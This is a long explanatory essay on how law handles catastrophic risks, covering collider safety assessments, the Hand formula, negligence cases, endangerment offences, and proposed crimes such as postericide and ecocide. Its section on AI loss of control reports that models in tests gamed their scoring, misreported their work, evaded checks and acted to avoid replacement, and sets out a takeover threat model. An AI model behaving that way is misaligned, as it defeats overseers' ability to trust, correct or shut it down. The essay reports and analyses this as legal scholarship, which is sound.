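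Cost-benefit analysis does no better. Judge Richard Posner estimated that the Brookhaven collider would produce a net loss of $100 million, using guesses about the value of its discoveries and the cost of human extinction. Johnson replaced two of the guesses with figures he considered equally reasonable and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

He proposes that judges examine the people and methods behind a safety assessment. They would ask how new and changeable the underlying theory is, how likely the scientists are to have made mistakes, whether groupthink may have affected their judgement, and whether they had a stake in the answer. Judges already assess the credibility of witnesses, so much of this would be familiar. This examination would also give them some basis for estimating the chance that a safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues' formula requires.

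CERN does poorly on these questions. In 1999 physicists said no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make black holes, but two years later theorists found that the new collider might do so if space had extra dimensions. CERN then relied on the prediction that black holes would evaporate, until a leading theorist questioned that prediction in 2004. Only people affiliated with CERN wrote the two main papers behind the 2008 safety case. Johnson still thought a disaster very unlikely, and he took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

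His method can show that an assurance is unreliable without showing that the experiment is dangerous. A small, close-knit field might do badly on his questions even if its work were harmless, since hardly anyone outside it could check the calculations. A poor result is therefore a better reason to order an independent review than to ban the experiment. Kent wants experts with no stake in the experiment to carry out the review well in advance, and Ord and colleagues suggest setting a team of devil's advocates against the team making the assessment. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, develops Johnson's approach into a legal mechanism that would examine the reliability of a risk assessment without estimating probabilities or choosing between scientific theories.

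### Dangers that nobody understands

If courts imposed liability only when the mechanism of harm was understood, they would often excuse the people who create the least understood dangers. The usual negligence test is based on what a reasonable person would have known, so it at least stops a laboratory from escaping liability by not looking for danger.

The test does not help when even a diligent investigation would have found nothing. It would be unfair to punish someone for a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen, but a regulator can still require research before the activity expands. Kent similarly suggests that colliders run cautious preliminary experiments to test the new physics before a full run.

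What people fail to understand also matters. A driver whose windscreen is painted black doesn't know what she will hit, but everyone understands how that ignorance can kill people, because she can't avoid obstacles she can't see. A physicist who doesn't know whether strange matter is stable has no comparable reason to expect harm.

### Loss of control over AI

In 2017, McKinnon grouped AI with the Large Hadron Collider among dangers for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory than for climate change. AI systems built since then make part of the feared route to catastrophe much less speculative. The table divides that route into five steps.

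| Step towards a catastrophe | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers build systems that can carry out long tasks on their own | Observed in ordinary use |
| Training produces behaviour the developers did not intend | Observed in tests and in ordinary use |
| A system deceives people or evades their checks | Observed, often in staged tests |
| It spreads or gains resources beyond its developers' control | Attempts in staged tests; otherwise conjecture |
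| People cannot regain control, and mass death follows | Conjecture |

In tests, AI models have exploited flaws in their scoring and misreported what they had done. Some have also acted to avoid being replaced, in scenarios that researchers designed to elicit this behavior. There is therefore observational evidence for the early steps of this route to catastrophe, whereas established theory counts against the early steps of the strangelet scenario. The conditions for harm are also growing as AI systems become more capable and people give them more tasks and more access.

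The gap is in the last two steps, because nobody has shown how a system would get from cheating in a test to defeating everyone who might shut it down. By Shue's standard, the complete mechanism is not yet well understood. The account would easily meet the German court's requirement of coherence, and might meet the intermediate standard in *Reserve Mining*. A court or regulator could reasonably accept the weaker standards for an order to test a system or delay its release, but require more before awarding damages or convicting anyone.

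Some writers would rely more on experts' probability estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had raised concerns before it was lost. The paper argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the probabilities of disaster claimed for AI are too large to raise the usual worry about letting minute chances of enormous losses dictate every decision. That is a fair answer, but an expert's estimate of the probability of an unprecedented event may have no firmer basis than Compton's three in a million. Evidence about the individual steps that would lead to harm is more useful to a court, because each side can test it.

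AI developers often acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why their systems behave as they do. A developer that is sued could argue that it therefore could not have foreseen the harm. The claimant could reply that the developer knew it could not predict the system's behaviour and released it anyway, which is evidence of the conscious disregard that recklessness requires. The claimant has the better argument if the developer gave the system powers that would obviously be dangerous if it misbehaved. The developer is then in much the same position as someone driving with a blacked-out windscreen, who can foresee a crash without knowing what the car will hit.

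But the admission does not prove that the risk was substantial. Doctors had good reason to recommend aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had long experience of its effects. The developer of a new AI model has no comparable record.

The admission also weakens any assurance the developer gives. Suppose a company puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, but its limited understanding of the system means there is a 10 percent chance that its assessment is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent when the assessment is flawed, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. These figures are illustrative, but a company that wants a court to accept a very low number has to show why its assessment is reliable.

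If courts treated a developer's admission of ignorance about its system as proof of guilt, developers would stop making such admissions. Judges can reduce this incentive to stay silent by holding every developer to what a reasonable developer would have known about the system, whether or not it admitted ignorance.

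## The requirement that prevention not cost too much

Even when everyone understands how an act could cause a catastrophe, the law limits how much people must give up to prevent it. The prevention cost is whatever they would give up to avoid or reduce the risk, including the benefits of the activity. The last of Shue's three conditions is that this cost not be too high, and in negligence law the cost also helps define carelessness.

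### The Hand formula

The best-known rule comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines of a barge, the *Anna C*, at a pier in New York harbour. The barge broke loose and drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

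Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it omits a precaution for which

*B < P × L*

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and it made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

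Economists apply the formula to each extra precaution and compare its cost with the *reduction* in expected loss it brings. If a $100 filter halves an expected loss of $150, it saves only $75 and is not worth buying. Keating (2003) explains in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* that, on this reading, people should keep spending on precautions until another penny would save less than a penny.

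The formula applies to a defendant even if its competitors are just as lax. The Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed a forecast that should have sent them into shelter. Only one line of coastal carriers equipped its tugs with radios, but Hand held the tugs liable because a set was cheap and fairly reliable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires (quoted in Whitney, *The T.J. Hooper*). He added that some precautions are essential even if everybody neglects them, but the case did not require him to go that far, since some tugs did carry radios.

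*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the ruling to companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that developers have a plan to halt work on a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The paper argues that a developer without such a plan may already be breaching its duty of care, whatever its rivals do. The comparison with radios holds for writing a plan, which is cheap. Carrying out the plan could cost billions of dollars, and a court would have to weigh that cost separately.

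When a precaution requires no sacrifice, even a remote danger can make it obligatory. In 1951 a ship's engineers carelessly let furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. Two days later the oil caught fire, probably ignited by hot metal from welding at a nearby wharf, and the fire damaged two ships under repair. Such oil is very hard to ignite on water, and the trial judge thought the ship's officers would have considered a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances. The owners of the damaged ships still won in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, which the Privy Council in London heard on appeal from an Australian court. Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money.

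In *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, Lord Reid contrasted the case with *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and badly injured a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, and one was likely to hit somebody only once in thousands of years. The House of Lords had held that the club acted reasonably in taking no steps against so small a risk. The rule in *Wagon Mound (No 2)* applies only to "real" risks, not far-fetched ones, so a court must decide whether a danger is credible before it considers the cost of preventing it.

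### A one-in-100,000 chance of ten million deaths

Suppose an act adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people. That is 100 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $1 billion, so under the Hand formula the defendant must take a precaution that costs $100 million and removes the risk. The defendant must do so even if the precaution removes only a fifth of the risk, because that reduction is worth $200 million.

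The figure of $10 million is close to what American agencies use. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the Department of Transportation's main value for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies derive such values mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. People endangered by a virus experiment have not accepted the risk in return for pay, so the usual figure may be too low for them. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, describes a similar mismatch in environmental regulation, where a factory's pollution may threaten people who gain nothing from the factory.

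But the result depends much more on the probability than on the value of a life. The table shows how the result changes if the probability is ten times higher or lower, for two precautions that would each remove the whole risk.

| Added probability | Expected deaths | Expected loss | Must the defendant spend $100 million? | Must it spend $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
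| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $1 billion | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | $100 million | Borderline | No |

Experts can easily disagree about the size of a risk by a factor of ten. Physicists' limits on the risk from the Brookhaven collider differed by a factor of up to 500.

A court often doesn't need an exact probability, because it can use the cost of a precaution to calculate how high the probability must be to justify it. The $100 million precaution is worthwhile if the probability is above one in a million, so a claimant has to show only that the probability is more likely than not above that level. If every credible estimate lies between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, the court need not choose among them, since all of them justify the precaution. The disagreement matters if half the evidence supports one in 100,000 and half supports one in ten million, which is below the threshold.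 A court that averages the two gets about one in 200,000 and requires the precaution, because the higher estimate accounts for nearly all of the average.

### Why rare mass deaths get less protection

Under the Hand formula, a factory whose pollution will kill about 100 people should spend as much on prevention as someone who creates a one-in-100,000 chance of killing ten million. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) argues that people usually take more care in cases like the factory's. Both acts endanger "statistical" lives, meaning that nobody knows in advance whose lives are at risk, but the number of people the factory will kill is fairly predictable, whereas the other act will most likely kill nobody.

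Part of the explanation is that common ways of estimating low probabilities tend to underestimate them. For example, a laboratory that has run an experiment 100 times without an accident may treat the risk as zero, although an accident with a one-in-100,000 chance would almost certainly not have happened yet. Decision makers may also have rational incentives to act as if a disaster were less likely than it is. A judgment-proof laboratory would not pay for most of the loss, and a minister who spends money on preventing a pandemic will probably leave office without a visible result.

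Lipsitch and colleagues see no ethical reason for this difference in protection. They also point out that society can sometimes predict deaths that individual decision makers cannot. If 1,000 laboratories each took a one-in-100,000 risk every year, the world should expect about one disaster a century. They regard the neglect of such risks as a market failure, which regulation or compulsory liability insurance might correct.

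This argument supports giving each expected death the same weight. It does not show that anyone should spend more on prevention than the Hand formula requires, so people who favour a stricter rule for catastrophes need another argument.

### Stricter tests

Keating argues for a stricter rule on grounds of fairness. Damages can restore a fair balance after an injury that money can repair, but nothing can repair a premature death, so the law has to be fair at the moment when someone imposes the risk. He thinks it is unfair to trade a danger to one person's life against a trivial benefit to somebody else. In a later paper, *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018), he objects that the distinctions between persons disappear when policy aims only at the highest total welfare.

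Juries seem to agree with him. Keating quotes lawyers' folk wisdom that a manufacturer should almost never defend a dangerous design by arguing that a safer one cost too much. The manufacturer would almost certainly lose and might also have to pay punitive damages.

Keating defends two standards from American regulatory statutes. Under the "safe" standard, a business must eliminate every significant risk, whatever the cost. Under the "feasible" standard, it must eliminate every significant risk it can without crippling the activity. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* notes that both are prominent in federal rules on environmental and workplace hazards. Judges have sometimes described similar duties. In *Hysell v. Swift Co* (1899), the Missouri Court of Appeals stated that people in unusually dangerous occupations must use "all appliances readily attainable known to science"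 to prevent accidents.

Economists object that money spent beyond the level set by the Hand formula could save more lives elsewhere. Keating replies that this reasoning leads to bizarre conclusions. He cites a statistician who calculated that being unmarried shortens a man's life by more than smoking does, and suggested that a rational government would set up computer dating services. His example is a fair warning against treating every hazard alike, but it does not answer the economists' objection when an agency has to choose between, say, better air filters and a larger stock of vaccines.

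British law has a test that falls between cost-benefit analysis and feasibility. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Judges have not fixed a ratio of cost to risk. The next table shows the results of four tests for the one-in-100,000 example, with an assumed ratio of three to one and, again, precautions that remove the whole risk.

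| Test | Most that the defendant must spend |
|---|---|
| Cost below the expected loss (Hand) | $1 billion |
| Cost not grossly disproportionate | $3 billion |
| All feasible precautions (Keating) | As much as the activity can bear, if the risk is significant |
| Cost not excessive (Shue) | No fixed limit; it depends on the possible loss and other urgent demands |

The feasibility test can be weaker than the Hand formula in a catastrophic case, though it looks much stricter. If the ten million victims could be anyone alive, each person's chance of dying is about one in 80 million. A regulator who considered each person's risk separately might find no significant risk and require nothing. The test also demands less of people who have less money. A laboratory with a budget of $20 million could not afford a $100 million precaution, so the test would not require it, even if the precaution would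 prevent an expected loss of $1 billion. The Missouri judges avoided that result for readily attainable safeguards, because they thought dangerous occupations should not go on without them.

Shue asks how little people may decently spend, given the dangers they are creating for others, rather than how much they would like to spend. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, he admits that more needs to be said about when the cost of further prevention becomes "inordinate". The philosopher Lauren Hartzell Nichols would leave cost out of the principle and consider it only during implementation. Shue replies that he cannot postpone the question because he is trying to state when action is required. A rule of liability must also address cost, since people need to know what they must do to avoid being sued.

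Shue also distinguishes an unfair burden from an excessive one. If earlier generations did nothing about a danger and the last chance to prevent it has arrived, the people alive now must act, though they may fairly demand compensation from those who failed to. By the same reasoning, a company could not refuse a precaution merely because its rivals had left it more than its share of the work.

The difficulty with Shue's test is that once a danger is likely enough to matter, its probability no longer limits spending on prevention. Two billion dollars is a small sum compared with ten million deaths, whether their probability is one in 100 or one in 100,000. The main limit is other urgent demands, such as clinics that the same money could build. A parliament can weigh prevention against those demands when it sets a budget, but a court hearing a claim against a company is badly placed to do so,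 because any money it lets the company save will probably not go to clinics.

### Stakes large enough to justify any cost

The Hand formula has a similar problem, because it can justify any expense to remove the slightest risk of extinction if enough future people are counted. At $10 million a life, preventing a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone alive is worth $80 million. If extinction would also deprive a trillion future people of their lives, and each counts equally, preventing the same chance is worth about $10 billion.

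If the stakes were infinite, the formula would give no guidance. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) explains that any chance of an infinite loss has an infinite expected loss, and every option carries some chance of one. Burning more fossil fuel might lead to the destruction of civilisation, but cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression, then militarist governments, then nuclear war. If the stakes are very large but finite, probabilities matter, and high emissions look clearly more dangerous than low ones.

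Rendall would rule out gambles with a few apocalyptic risks, such as runaway climate change and nuclear war, that are supported by good theory and evidence. He accepts that new technology will probably lengthen the list, and thinks extreme caution would then be reasonable. His restriction makes the problem arise less often, but it leaves open how much people should give up to avoid a risk on the list.

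Shulman and Thornley offer ordinary cost-benefit analysis as a better limit for public policy. They argue that a government that gave overwhelming weight to the existence of future generations would have to impose extreme burdens on living people, perhaps cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges, and that voters would reject such a policy. Cost-benefit analysis is based on what citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death, so it rarely justifies spending much more of their money than is in their interest.

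Far more prevention would meet this requirement than governments now pay for. Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. With the lowest official value of a life and a steep discount for delay, the benefit is $646 billion, about 80 percent of it to Americans already alive.

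The 0.1-point figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points on those cautious assumptions, and at about 0.025 points with the department's main value of a life and a 3 percent discount rate. They also make a narrower case that does not depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century. If one costs the United States $16 trillion, cutting the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

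A court could limit the harm it considers by counting only living people. Preventing a one-in-100,000 risk of human extinction would then be worth $100 to each person, or $800 billion in total. That sum is enormous, but it does not depend on guesses about the distant future. People who think extinction is worse than eight billion deaths will consider this figure too low.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it can be worth spending more on prevention than the expected loss alone would justify, to keep options open when a harm is irreversible and to insure against the worst outcomes when a harm is catastrophic. He insists that cost still limits which precautions are justified, partly because precautions can do irreversible harm of their own.

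A judge could be right to delay an experiment even if a permanent ban would be a mistake, because a delay allows time to learn whether the experiment is dangerous. Suppose an experiment is worth $2 billion, with a 90 percent chance that it is harmless and a 10 percent chance that it carries an expected loss of $10 billion. The average loss is $1 billion, so running the experiment now gives an expected net gain of $1 billion and passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose a one-year study, costing $100 million including the delay, would reveal whether the experiment is dangerous. Waiting then gives an expected net gain of $1.7 billion, because the researchers can cancel the experiment if it is dangerous.

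### Giving up the activity as a precaution

A laboratory that cannot afford a $100 million precaution can still remove the risk by not running its experiment. In principle, the Hand formula covers that choice by counting the experiment's lost benefits as the burden. But courts in negligence cases usually ask how carefully someone did something, and rarely whether they should have done it at all. Judge Hand, for example, considered whether the bargee should have been on board, but did not consider whether the owner should have kept a barge in such a busy harbour.

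Suppose the experiment would yield knowledge worth $150 million, and the precaution would cost $100 million and cut the expected loss from $1 billion to $100 million. Even with the precaution, the experiment would leave the world $50 million worse off on average, so the best choice is not to run it. Yet a laboratory that took every worthwhile precaution would have met its duty of care and would owe nothing in negligence if a pandemic followed. Under strict liability, it would also have to count the remaining $100 million expected loss when deciding whether to run the experiment, provided it could pay the damages.

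Courts have reason to avoid deciding whether prevention costs too much when it means banning a line of research. They would have to value all of that research, which takes as much guesswork as Judge Posner's calculations for the Brookhaven collider, and a mistaken ban would sacrifice the research's benefits for nothing.

The comparison is easier if there is a safer way to do most of the same work. If researchers could learn nine-tenths as much from a harmless strain of the virus, giving up the dangerous one would cost only $15 million. American judges already make similar comparisons in product liability cases, where a claimant often has to show that the manufacturer could have used a safer design.

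English cases also give the idea some support. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. In *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, the Privy Council added that *Bolton v Stone* would almost certainly have gone the other way if the activity had been unlawful. A legislature can therefore spare the courts much of the weighing of risk against benefit by banning a type of experiment. A laboratory that goes ahead anyway will find it hard to argue that the value of the research justified even a very small risk.

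## Criminal offences of risking a catastrophe

The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a laboratory that could never pay for the damage a pandemic would cause, but its director can still go to prison for an endangerment offence, whether or not a pandemic follows.

For some endangerment offences, the prosecutor must show that the act put a real person at risk. Lawyers call this concrete endangerment. A laboratory might commit it by venting contaminated air while people were walking past. In abstract endangerment, the legislature bans a type of act because it is usually dangerous, and the prosecutor only has to show that the defendant did it. Drunk driving, for example, is a crime even on an empty road. A few offences fall in between and cover conduct "fit to" produce a harm. The act must be capable of causing the harm, but nobody has to be exposed to it, so venting the same air onto a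 deserted street would count.

Attempted murder also requires no harmful result, but it is a different kind of wrong from endangerment. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff calls it an attack, meaning an act intended to do harm. Someone who endangers others creates a risk as a side effect of doing something else. An attacker whose victim survives has failed, whereas a reckless driver who hits nobody may be relieved. Culpable endangerment displays indifference rather than the hostility an attacker shows towards the victim.

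A virus experiment that harms nobody is not a failed attack, so a prosecutor would have to treat it as endangerment, which is harder to prosecute. English and American law have general rules against attempting a crime but, as Duff notes, no equally general rule against endangering people. An English prosecutor has to find an offence, such as dangerous driving, that covers the particular kind of danger.

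### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, and many states have copied parts of it. Section 211.2, on reckless endangerment, covers any conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury. The words "may place" extend it to conduct that might not have put anyone in danger. The section also presumes both danger and recklessness when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, even if he thought it was unloaded, so a man who played Russian roulette on a sleeping woman would be guilty.

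The defendant must also have acted recklessly. Under the Code, this means that he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that disregarding it was a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in his situation.

Section 220.2 deals with catastrophes. A person commits the crime of risking a catastrophe if he

1. creates a risk
2. of a catastrophe
3. by using fire, explosives or other dangerous means, such as flood, poison gas, radioactive material or "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage",
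4. and does so recklessly.

The same section makes it a crime to cause a catastrophe or to fail to take reasonable measures against one. The second offence applies only to people who know they have a legal duty to act, or who did or agreed to the act that created the threat.

The Code does not define "catastrophe". Pennsylvania's highest court has read it as widespread injury or damage, which covers a large fire as well as a pandemic. The penalties are modest for the worst cases. Under the Code, risking a catastrophe is a misdemeanour, as is endangering one person, and carries at most a year in jail. Recklessly causing a catastrophe is a felony. Pennsylvania makes risking one a felony too, with a maximum of seven years.

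Scholars disagree about whether the result should matter so much. Duff, in *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, accepts that a dangerous act deserves a heavier sentence if it kills someone, but thinks the difference should be modest. In Britain, careless driving carries only a fine, while causing death by careless driving carries up to five years in prison. Duff's argument is stronger for catastrophes than for driving, because the worst catastrophes would leave no court to impose the heavier sentence. Any deterrence would have to come from the penalty for creating the risk.

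### Pier 34 and Amtrak 188

Pennsylvania courts have applied the state's version of section 220.2 several times. According to ELR's summary of *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the defendants had poured large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. The state's highest court upheld their convictions for risking a catastrophe without requiring proof of actual harm, and it made no difference that the government had contained much of the pollution. The defendants could not benefit from someone else's success in limiting the danger, a treatment of near misses that civil law rarely allows.

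A harder case, *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny* (2005), arose from the collapse of Pier 34 on the Delaware River in Philadelphia. Michael Asbell owned the pier and Eli Karetny ran a nightclub on it. According to the evidence summarised by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, engineers had warned both men since 1995 that the pier was unsound. The men refused to rebuild it because of the cost, and stopped paying for monitoring. On the morning of 18 May 2000, an engineer told them it would probably collapse between eight and nine o'clock that evening. Karetny had employees cover the cracks with steel plates, a rug and large flowerpots. The club opened as usual, and at about eight o'clock the pier fell into the river, killing three women and injuring 43 people.

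The dispute was about whether the men had *used* dangerous means, not whether there was enough evidence of recklessness for a trial. Two lower courts had thrown out the charge of risking a catastrophe, reasoning that the men had only failed to stop an old pier from falling down. The state's highest court reinstated it. The court reasoned that ignoring the danger might not have been enough by itself, but the men had also advertised the club, kept it open and hidden the cracks. It added that the means don't have to be dangerous in themselves, as long as they could cause a catastrophe in the circumstances.

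By this reasoning, a laboratory that lets its filters decay has probably not risked a catastrophe if the building is empty, but probably has if it keeps experimenting and conceals the engineer's report. The judges decided only that the prosecution had enough evidence to go to trial, however, and the jury at the two men's trial in 2006 could not agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pier 34 trial ends in 2 pleas* (2007) reports that Karetny then pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter and reckless endangerment, and prosecutors dropped the catastrophe charge against him. Asbell pleaded no contest, which has the same legal effect as a guilty plea, to those two offences and to risking a catastrophe. The judge sentenced Karetny to nine to 18 months of house arrest and Asbell to 11 to 22 months, according to the newspaper's *Ex-owner of deadly Pier 34 freed from house arrest* (2008).

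The prosecution of Brandon Bostian, an Amtrak train driver, shows how much depends on the defendant's state of mind. On 12 May 2015 he drove Train 188 into a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles per hour, more than twice the limit. The train derailed, killing eight people and injuring more than 200. Prosecutors charged him with causing a catastrophe rather than risking one, and with involuntary manslaughter and more than 200 counts of reckless endangerment.

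Both sides agreed on the facts of the derailment but disagreed about whether it was a crime, according to WHYY's *First day of trial for Amtrak engineer focuses on key question*. Federal investigators had found that the engineer, Bostian, lost "situational awareness", possibly because he was listening to radio reports of people throwing rocks at other trains (Railfan & Railroad (2022)). A trial judge dismissed the charges in 2019 because she did not think his conduct was criminally reckless, but an appeal court reinstated them the next year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reports. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all charges after deliberating for less than 90 minutes.

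Juries do not give reasons, but the acquittal is consistent with the definition of recklessness, because a driver who has lost track of where he is cannot consciously disregard the danger of the next curve. The victims still received compensation through the $265 million in civil settlements that Amtrak had agreed to pay (Associated Press, *Amtrak engineer cleared in trial over deadly 2015 crash*, 2022).

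### Postericide

National offences such as these were not written with human extinction in mind. McKinnon's proposed international crime, which she calls postericide, is. She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Her argument has four premises:

1. People can now create or worsen what she calls an extinction mechanism, a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued.
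2. When such a mechanism is operating, it does massive damage to human security, meaning people's reliable access to the basic goods they need.
3. Some of the conduct that creates this danger is wrongful, because powerful people or organisations engage in it intentionally or recklessly.
4. International criminal law exists to protect basic human rights against widespread or systematic violations, or to condemn wrongs on behalf of humanity as a whole.

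She concludes that international criminal law should cover such conduct if it raises the likelihood of near extinction above Shue's threshold. She expects only states and large organisations could usually commit the crime, because it would require systematic conduct. Ordinary people who emit greenhouse gases in daily life would not be guilty.

The second premise lets McKinnon avoid the old dispute over whether extinction is bad because it would prevent future lives or end human progress. She thinks international courts are unlikely to act on such reasons, whereas they already deal with threats to life and safety. Her premise is most convincing for a slow collapse, which people would live through. If a collider destroyed the Earth in an instant, nobody would experience any insecurity. She could answer that people are secure only if their safety will last.

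The fourth premise is also open to dispute. The philosopher Larry May holds that international crimes usually involve attacks on people as members of a particular group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. Postericide threatens everyone alike, so his theory would exclude it. McKinnon rejects this part of his theory, and a threat to every group does seem to be at least as much an international concern as a threat to one.

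The most serious difficulty is defining the crime. McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving, where the prosecutor has to show only that the driver was over the limit, not that the particular journey was dangerous. But a police officer can measure a driver's blood alcohol without assessing the danger of the journey, and legislators chose the limit using records of many crashes. Postericide bans whatever type of conduct creates or worsens an extinction mechanism, so a court cannot tell whether an act is banned without deciding what it could cause. The prosecutor would therefore still have to prove much of the act's danger, with no record of past extinctions to help.

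McKinnon acknowledges that she does not discuss what prevention through such a law would cost, what would excuse a defendant, how to tell one danger from another, what the punishment should be or which real cases might qualify. She illustrates the crime with two imaginary cases, a president who wrecks an international climate agreement and a company whose project to cool the planet ends abruptly when the company collapses. She does not say at what point either would cross Shue's threshold.

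The most important omission is the harm that could come from not taking the risk, because a risk is reckless only if it is unjustified. Suppose a government cools the planet artificially to prevent a famine, knowing that a sudden stop would be disastrous. Whether that is a crime or a sensible emergency measure depends on how much harm people would have suffered without the project. McKinnon also concedes that the new crime might weaken an already fragile system of international courts, or lead those responsible to hide what they are doing and so increase the danger.

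### Ecocide, AGI crimes and climate homicide

In June 2021, an expert panel proposed adding ecocide to the crimes that the International Criminal Court can try. Under the panel's definition, a person commits ecocide by acting unlawfully or wantonly while knowing of a "substantial likelihood" that the act will cause severe environmental damage that is also widespread or long-term. An act is wanton if it shows reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

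Kate Mackintosh, deputy co-chair of the panel that drafted the definition of ecocide, explains in *200 Words to Save the Planet* that the crime is one of endangerment. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the damage occurred, or that it would not have occurred without the defendant's act. If the act broke a national or international law, the prosecutor would not have to weigh the act's benefits either.

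But the definition would miss many catastrophic risks, since a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster is hardly a "substantial likelihood". The panel seems to have had fairly probable damage in mind, such as the destruction of a forest, and its wording does not clearly let a prosecutor argue that a greater harm makes up for a low probability.

Legislators have been more cautious than the panel. Belgium's new criminal code, approved in 2024, includes ecocide but requires actual damage. The European Union adopted a directive on environmental crime the same year and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into national law. Some of its ordinary offences cover conduct that is merely likely to cause serious harm. The aggravated offences, which the preamble compares to ecocide, apply only if the conduct has destroyed an ecosystem or caused it widespread and lasting damage. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa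 formally proposed making ecocide an international crime in September 2024.

The legal scholar Kamil Mamak has discussed "AGI crimes", offences intended to reduce the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Legislators could make it a crime to recklessly endanger humanity with AI, but jurors would then have to judge how a system might escape human control and cause mass death, which is still conjecture. Legislators could instead make it a crime to train a model above a certain size without a licence, which jurors could judge from records of the computing power used. The licensing offence would be far easier to prove, but it would also punish harmless projects and miss dangerous models below the limit.

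Arkush and Braman, by contrast, rely on deaths that have already occurred in *Climate Homicide*. They argue that American prosecutors could charge fossil fuel companies with every type of homicide short of first-degree murder. They cite a 1980 industry document that called the likely effects of climate change "globally catastrophic", and argue that the companies then misled the public for decades. No prosecutor had brought such a charge when they wrote in 2024.

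Causation is the obvious obstacle to convicting companies over deaths from climate change. Arkush and Braman cite a study that attributed 35 percent of heat-related deaths in selected American cities between 1991 and 2018 to climate change. From that figure alone, jurors could not be sure that any particular victim would otherwise have lived, and each company is responsible for only part of the warming. Arkush and Braman reply that contributing substantially to a death, or hastening it, can be enough. That makes a conviction easier, but jurors would still have to connect the company to someone's death.

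A charge of reckless endangerment does not require a death. Public Citizen and Fair and Just Prosecution's *Charging Big Oil Companies/CEOs with Reckless Endangerment* (2024) proposes such a charge under New York law, which punishes conduct that recklessly creates "a substantial risk of serious physical injury to another person". The memo argues that this covers a risk to the public at large. According to National Observer (2024), one supporter thought this case could be easier to make than the manslaughter or murder charges proposed earlier against oil companies in Arizona over a heatwave.

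A prosecutor would still have to prove causation under this charge, although what has to be caused is different. The memo attributes 3.15 percent of all carbon dioxide and methane emissions since the start of the industrial revolution to ExxonMobil's emissions after 1965. A prosecutor would have to show that this share created a substantial risk to New Yorkers by itself. The memo therefore adds the companies' alleged disinformation, which it says led to further emissions by others. If true, this makes the companies' contribution larger, but the effect of disinformation is much harder to measure than the carbon in a barrel of oil.

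| Offence | What must have happened | State of mind | Are benefits weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|
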